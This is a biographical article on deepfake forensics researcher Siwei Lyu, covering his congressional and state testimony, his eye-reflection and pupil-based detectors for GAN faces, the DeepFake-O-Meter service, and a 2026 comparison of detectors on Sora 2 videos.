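The hearing opened with a video of Representative Michael Waltz, an Army veteran, cheering for Navy football. Lyu's group had made it by transferring the facial expressions of another congressman, Don Beyer, to Waltz, and the voice was Beyer's. The only footage of Waltz they used was a one-minute YouTube clip that took half an hour to find, according to the hearing transcript, *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2020). Training and production took about eight hours on a computer that cost about $3,000.

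In his written testimony in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) said that no single detection method would be a "silver bullet" and that a solution would probably combine several. Detectors did well on benchmarks, he added, but nobody had yet tested them on real-life deepfakes. He thought attackers had the advantage because they could adjust their programs whenever someone published a new detector. When Beyer asked whether there was any way out of this cat-and-mouse game, Lyu said he was pessimistic because the problem his field studies keeps changing, unlike those in other fields.

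He also suggested that software could add "adversarial noise" to videos before people upload them. These changes are too faint to see but make face-detection programs fail. A forger would then have to mark the face by hand in every frame, and a minute of video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames. This would slow down casual forgers, but only if they had no other face detector that still worked. The noise also cannot protect footage that is already online, and the Waltz video needed only a minute of such footage. Lyu's group kept working on the idea. Li, who completed a doctorate under Lyu in 2020, lists papers with him on disrupting face detection and landmark extraction as late as 2025.

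Lyu advised Congress that regulation should "cover the act instead of the tool". His example was the Waltz video, which his group had made with a variational autoencoder. Many people associated deepfakes with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, but a law about GANs would not have covered the video. The day before the hearing, the full committee had approved a bill on deepfake research called the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act.

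Most research on countering deepfakes depended on funding from DARPA, which had supported Lyu since 2016. He asked for more civilian research through the NSF and suggested that it create an Emerging Technologies Directorate, since the topic did not fit well into any existing one. He clearly stood to benefit, as the NSF also paid for much of his work, but civilian funding did lag behind military funding.

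### Should researchers release their code?

Free software had made deepfakes easy to produce, and Lyu warned that a government with more money and staff could refine it for disinformation campaigns. His most contentious suggestion was that the NSF consider an ethics review for proposals on dual-use technology, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, and mandatory controls on what grantees release. He also wanted compulsory ethics training for researchers on NSF-funded AI projects. His own group did not distribute the program behind the Waltz video. Farid similarly argued at the hearing that scientists could publish their findings but hold back code and data, or build a watermark into whatever their programs generate.

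Some of the best evidence against such limits comes from Lyu's own work. Because the Albany group had released its trained head-pose detector, Lutz and Bassett could show that it had learned to recognize Nicolas Cage. The Celeb-DF comparison covered only detectors whose code was public or whose developers would share it. Without that code, it would have taken longer to challenge the high scores on older benchmarks.

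The detectors in these examples are hard to separate from the programs that make fakes, which is where a supporter of limits could say the danger lies. Researchers need realistic fakes to test detectors, and the Celeb-DF team got them by improving an existing face-swap method. Lyu also told the subcommittee that the same technology could cut film costs, dub messages into other languages and disguise whistleblowers while keeping their expressions.

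NSF rules would also not have covered most of this software. Li and Lyu traced the face-swap algorithm to a 2017 paper on image translation by three researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, and the popular tools were already on GitHub for anyone to copy. A review of federal grants could still have kept a few unusually good generators out of circulation, but this modest benefit would be worth having only if the rules left detectors and test data open to other scientists.

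In March 2022 the NSF created a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, its first new directorate in more than 30 years. As in Lyu's proposal, it supports emerging technologies across established fields. It also took over the program that later funded his training project on online deception. But its main purpose is to turn research into products and strengthen American industry, not to house subjects such as media forensics. Its creation did not settle whether grantees should face controls on releasing dual-use code. The directorate grew largely out of congressional concern about competition with China, and there is no sign that Lyu's testimony led to it.

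### The State Senate and awards

In November 2019 Lyu testified again, at a New York State Senate hearing on protecting consumer data and privacy on online platforms. That year Albany also made him a full professor, and Google gave him a $50,000 Faculty Research Award for a project on using physiological signals to expose fake videos, a line of work that had begun with the study of blinking.

He also received two research awards from his university system, the University at Albany President's Award and the SUNY Chancellor's Award. University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu, PhD* dates them to 2017 and 2018 respectively, while Lyu's curriculum vitae lists them under 2018 and 2019.

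## The move to Buffalo, the Media Forensic Lab and later honors

In 2020 Lyu left Albany for the University at Buffalo, another SUNY campus, as a SUNY Empire Innovation Professor. The title comes from the Empire Innovation Program, which gives SUNY campuses state money to recruit and keep faculty with strong research records. At Buffalo he founded the Media Forensic Lab, which the university often calls the Media Forensics Lab. DARPA continued to support his work with a $448,000 grant that ran until 2024.

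### Light reflections in the eyes

One of the lab's first detectors was for GAN-generated portraits of people who do not exist. By 2020 these were convincing enough that people used them as profile pictures for fake social media accounts. Because the whole picture is synthetic, it has no seam or blurred patch from a face swap, so Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) looked at the eyes instead in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*.

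The cornea, the clear front of the eye, reflects like a curved mirror. A window in front of a person appears as a small bright spot in each eye, and the two spots should have nearly the same shape because both eyes face the same scene. A GAN's training does not directly require the reflections to match, so in a synthetic face one eye may have more spots than the other, or the spots may differ in shape or position.

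The program first finds the face and crops out the eyes. It locates the round edge of each cornea with an edge detector and an algorithm that searches for circles. Inside each circle it keeps only the pixels above a brightness threshold, which separates the reflection from the darker iris. It then shifts one eye's bright area onto the other's and measures the overlap:

IoU = |L ∩ R| / |L ∪ R|

L and R are the two sets of bright pixels, and IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose the left eye has 40 bright pixels, the right has 50, and 30 coincide. The union then contains 60 pixels, and the score is 0.5. A perfect match scores 1, and a low score suggests that a GAN generated the image.

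Hu and colleagues took real faces from a collection of Flickr photographs and synthetic ones from a website that displays the output of StyleGAN2, then a leading face generator. The two groups' scores were clearly separated, although the draft the team put online in September 2020 gives no overall figure. In the university's announcement, *How to spot deepfakes?*, Bankhead (2021) called the tool 94% effective on portrait-like photos but did not say whether this meant accuracy or AUC.

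The method needs what the team called a portrait setting:

- The face points straight at the camera.
- Lamps, windows and other sources of reflections are far from the eyes.
- Both eyes can see all of those sources.

A lamp close to one side of the face can produce different reflections in the two eyes, and the program may label a real photograph fake. If an eye is hidden or has no reflection, the program has nothing to compare. A forger could also paint in matching reflections, though Hu and colleagues expected this to take some skill.

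The test pictures suited the method because GANs tend to reproduce the portrait poses of their training photographs. Lyu and researchers at Albany tried to relax the conditions in two later papers. In *Robust Attentive Deep Neural Network for Detecting GAN-Generated Faces*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) warned that the original method's false positives "may rise significantly" outside a portrait setting. They replaced its fixed comparison with a neural network that learns to spot differences between the irises. On 100 fakes and 500 real faces, the network caught 85% of the fakes, and 89% of the faces it flagged were fake. That works out to about ten false alarms, or about 2% of the real faces.

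But the team had started with 5,000 pictures of each kind and discarded about a quarter because the program could not find both irises. An investigator would get no result for a picture like that.

The other paper examined pupils, which are round or elliptical in most real photographs but often irregular in GAN-generated faces. In *Eyes Tell All*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) fitted an ellipse to each pupil and measured how closely the pupil's outline matched it. The method achieved an AUC of 91% on 1,600 real and 1,600 synthetic faces. It does not need reflections, but it could flag real faces as fake when an eye disease has made the pupils irregular.

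The synthetic faces in all three papers came from StyleGAN2, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods work on faces from other generators. StyleGAN2 had already largely eliminated the mismatched eye colors that an earlier detector looked for. A later generator could also eliminate the flaws in reflections and pupils, much as forgers had fixed the missing blinks.

### The DeepFake-O-Meter

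Lyu had told Congress that a solution would probably combine several detectors. The lab's public website, the DeepFake-O-Meter, lets anyone run several on the same file. Li, Zhang and colleagues described the first version in *DeepFake-o-meter* (2021). According to *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (2022), the site had 12 detectors, and users submitted a video file or a link and received the results by email. Ju, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the site and extended it to sound recordings, as described in *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (2024).

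Users of version 2.0 create an account, upload an image, video or recording, and pick from the detectors for that kind of file. The version launched with 18 detectors: six for images, seven for video and five for audio. Users can add what they know about the file's origin and choose whether to share the file for research. An ordinary account allows 30 submissions a day.

The detectors come from more than a dozen research groups and often need incompatible supporting software, so the lab packages each one in its own container with everything it needs to run. A scheduler divides the work among eight graphics processors and gives lower priority to people who submit many files. Each detector takes an average of about 30 seconds to analyze an image or audio recording and about 90 seconds to analyze a video.

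Four of the 18 detectors came from Lyu's lab at Buffalo. One detects lip-sync fakes, in which a forger changes the mouth to match a different soundtrack. It compares the mouth in neighboring frames and in frames from different parts of the video where the mouth is open by a similar amount. Another detects fake speech by traces of the vocoder, the part of a speech generator that produces the final sound wave. The researchers trained it to identify the vocoder used as well as whether a recording was fake, so that it would rely on those traces.

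The site presents each detector's score as the likelihood that the file is fake. Ju and colleagues explained that the score actually measures how closely the file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training data, and they cautioned against treating it as a definite answer.

When fakes are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections, as they can in the search for hidden messages. A detector's results therefore need careful reading even when its error rate is known.

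Detectors can also disagree because they are built to find different kinds of fakes. Five of the seven video detectors look for face swaps and two for lip-sync fakes. If a forger has altered only the mouth, the first five may give low scores and the other two high ones, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer. Several of the image detectors were trained on images from ProGAN, an early face and object generator, and may miss images from newer programs. One of the face-swap detectors is the improved warping detector from Albany, which had done poorly on Celeb-DF.

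Trusting any single high score is no safer. If seven detectors each had a false positive rate of 5% and made their errors independently, at least one would flag about 30% of authentic videos. The site is most useful to someone who has other evidence about the file and reads the results page's explanation of what each detector was built to find.

The site received 4,091 tasks from 445 people between February 8 and June 1, 2024. By January 2026 people had used it more than 27,000 times, according to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu named director of Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2026). These figures show demand for such a service but not its accuracy, and Ju and colleagues left a thorough test on real-world files for later.

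### Detectors on newer fakes

Lyu lists a $39,000 grant in 2024 from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to evaluate deepfake detection in the real world. Google gave him another $65,000 for similar work on audio and video in 2024–2025.

A test by another group in 2026 shows how badly detectors can do on a new kind of fake. Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), in *ExposeAnyone*, compared their own detector with many others, first on four established collections and then on videos from Sora 2, an OpenAI program that generates whole videos. The figures are average AUCs, in percent:

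| Detector | Four established collections | Sora 2 videos |
|---|---|---|
| AltFreezing | 90.3 | 27.3 |
| DFD-FCG | 91.0 | 48.6 |
| ForensicsAdapter | 90.3 | 61.3 |
| EFFORT | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| ExposeAnyone | 95.2 | 94.4 |

AltFreezing is one of the video detectors on the DeepFake-O-Meter. Its score of 27.3% is worse than guessing and means that it usually rated a real video as more suspicious than a fake one. A low score on fully synthetic video is not surprising, because AltFreezing was built for face swaps, but a user who uploaded such a video could easily be reassured by the result. Severe compression also lowered AltFreezing's AUC by 36.7 points on one of the older collections, compared with 2.0 points for ExposeAnyone.

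The Sora 2 test used only 12 real and 12 fake videos of each of three people. Shiohara and colleagues assembled the videos for the experiment, so the results show how detection performs on an unfamiliar generator but do not give an error rate for the fakes that circulate online.

ExposeAnyone does better by checking only whether the person in a video moves their face the way that person normally does when speaking. The researchers, from the University of Tokyo and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, described facial movement with 53 numbers per frame, 50 for expression and three for the jaw. They added random noise to the numbers from 445 hours of ordinary video and trained a network to predict the noise from the noisy numbers and the soundtrack. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn how faces usually move with speech.

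The next step adapts the network to one person with a small set of extra parameters, learned from genuine videos of them. For a suspicious video, the program adds noise again and computes

A = (prediction error with the extra parameters) / (prediction error without them)

If the person is genuine, the extra parameters should help, so A should be low. Dividing by the second error matters because some speech is harder to predict, whoever is talking. The ratio separated real videos from fakes, but the error with the extra parameters did not do so on its own.

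The researchers used no fakes in training, so the detector cannot learn to rely on the flaws of one generator. But ExposeAnyone needs genuine videos of the person, so it cannot be used when none are available or when the face belongs to no real person. It is also slow, taking 25 seconds to check an eight-second clip on a powerful graphics processor, not counting the time needed to extract the facial movements.

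The result reached the news in July 2026. One Chinese report, Liu's *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%* (2026), gave the detector's accuracy as more than 95% and said it correctly identified nearly 95% of the Sora 2 fakes. The paper's figures are AUCs, which measure neither accuracy nor the share of fakes correctly identified.

Farid, Lyu's former adviser, was much gloomier that summer. In June PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that deepfakes had shaken his confidence in his own skill. In July he said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). By October his personal estimate, not a measurement, was that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.

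The ExposeAnyone result is compatible with Farid's position, because the method starts with a known person and a supply of genuine footage, whereas a forensic examiner has to deal with whatever file arrives, often without knowing who is in it or how someone made it. Farid helped develop this approach in 2019, in a project with Shruti Agarwal and others to protect world leaders. That method needed about an hour of video for each person, while ExposeAnyone can work with a few minutes or less. The improvement helps politicians, celebrities and anyone else with enough genuine video, but it leaves most of Farid's problem unsolved.

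### Public training and testimony

Since 2021 Lyu has also co-directed Buffalo's Center for Information Integrity, where researchers from different fields work together to study and counter unreliable information. He co-edited a book on the subject, *Truth Seeking in Our Age of (Mis)Information Overload*, which SUNY Press published in 2024.

In 2021 the NSF gave Lyu's team $750,000 to plan a "disinformation range," a place to practice recognizing false information online. It then gave the team $5 million, his largest grant, for a 2022–2024 project called Deception Awareness and Resilience Training (DART). The team developed game-based lessons, aimed particularly at older adults, on how to recognize scams and other online deception. The grant also helped pay for version 2.0 of the DeepFake-O-Meter.

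On September 20, 2024, Lyu raised similar concerns by video with members of the New York State Assembly's committees on consumer affairs and on science and technology. He described scams in which criminals use a cloned voice to authorize money transfers, and the harm deepfake pornography does to its victims. According to Nealon (2024), in *Lyu calls for regulations for generative AI*, Lyu wanted AI companies to build more safeguards into their tools and social media companies to label deepfakes. He also called for the justice system to hold makers of harmful fakes accountable.

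In 2019 Lyu had urged Congress to regulate what people do with the tools rather than the tools themselves. The last of his 2024 requests fits that advice, but the first would also apply to the tools. The change makes sense given how the tools had developed. In 2019 a forger could run free face-swap software at home, and often no company could stop them. By 2024, as Lyu told the committees, a user could type a description into an online service and have a realistic fake within minutes. A company that runs such a service can refuse the request, though this doesn't affect software people run on their own computers.

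He returned to the same two committees on October 14, 2025, for a hearing on consumer protection and data privacy. Nealon (2025), in *Lyu urges protections against AI scams in Assembly testimony*, listed his proposals:

- Companies should disclose what personal data they collect, how they use it and who receives it.
- They should collect only what they strictly need.
- The state should write rules for independent audits of AI systems.
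- Lawmakers should support reliable detectors and ways to remove a person's data from a trained model.
- The state should pay for public education, especially for teenagers and older adults.

He argued for the first two on the grounds that deepfakes are made from photographs and voice recordings. Limits on collection could keep some of this material from people who would misuse it, but they would do little to protect people who already appear in public videos.

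Lyu's curriculum vitae lists testimony to the US House in 2019, 2024 and 2025, but the university's reports place the 2024 and 2025 hearings in the New York State Assembly.

In 2026 he warned about deepfakes in live video calls. University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Featured on Scripps News Discussing Real-Time Deepfakes* summarized his view that some simple tricks still expose an impostor, but people may soon need extra precautions to confirm who they are talking to. Calling the person back on a known number, for instance, does not depend on finding a flaw in the video. A detector as slow as ExposeAnyone would help little during a live video call.

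### Honors and the 2026 directorship

Most of Lyu's professional honors came within a year of each other, and their citations all concern his work against synthetic or altered media:

- October 2021: the Technological Innovation (Academic) Award of IEEE's northeastern US region, for technologies that counter deepfakes
- November 2021: Fellow of IEEE, in the class of 2022, "for contributions to counter-technologies of AI-synthesized fake media"
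- 2022: Fellow of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), "for contributions to the counter-technologies of DeepFakes"
- 2022: Distinguished Member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), "for contributions to the detection of synthesized or manipulated multimedia"

He has also chaired a committee on image authenticity in NIST's organization for developing forensic science standards. In 2025 he became a SUNY Distinguished Professor, a rank above full professor.

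On January 1, 2026, Lyu became director of Buffalo's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, succeeding the computer scientist Jinjun Xiong. The university created the institute in 2021 by merging two older ones, and its work extends well beyond forensics to areas including health care, education and clean energy. Lyu also directs the Media Forensic Lab, according to his University at Buffalo home page.
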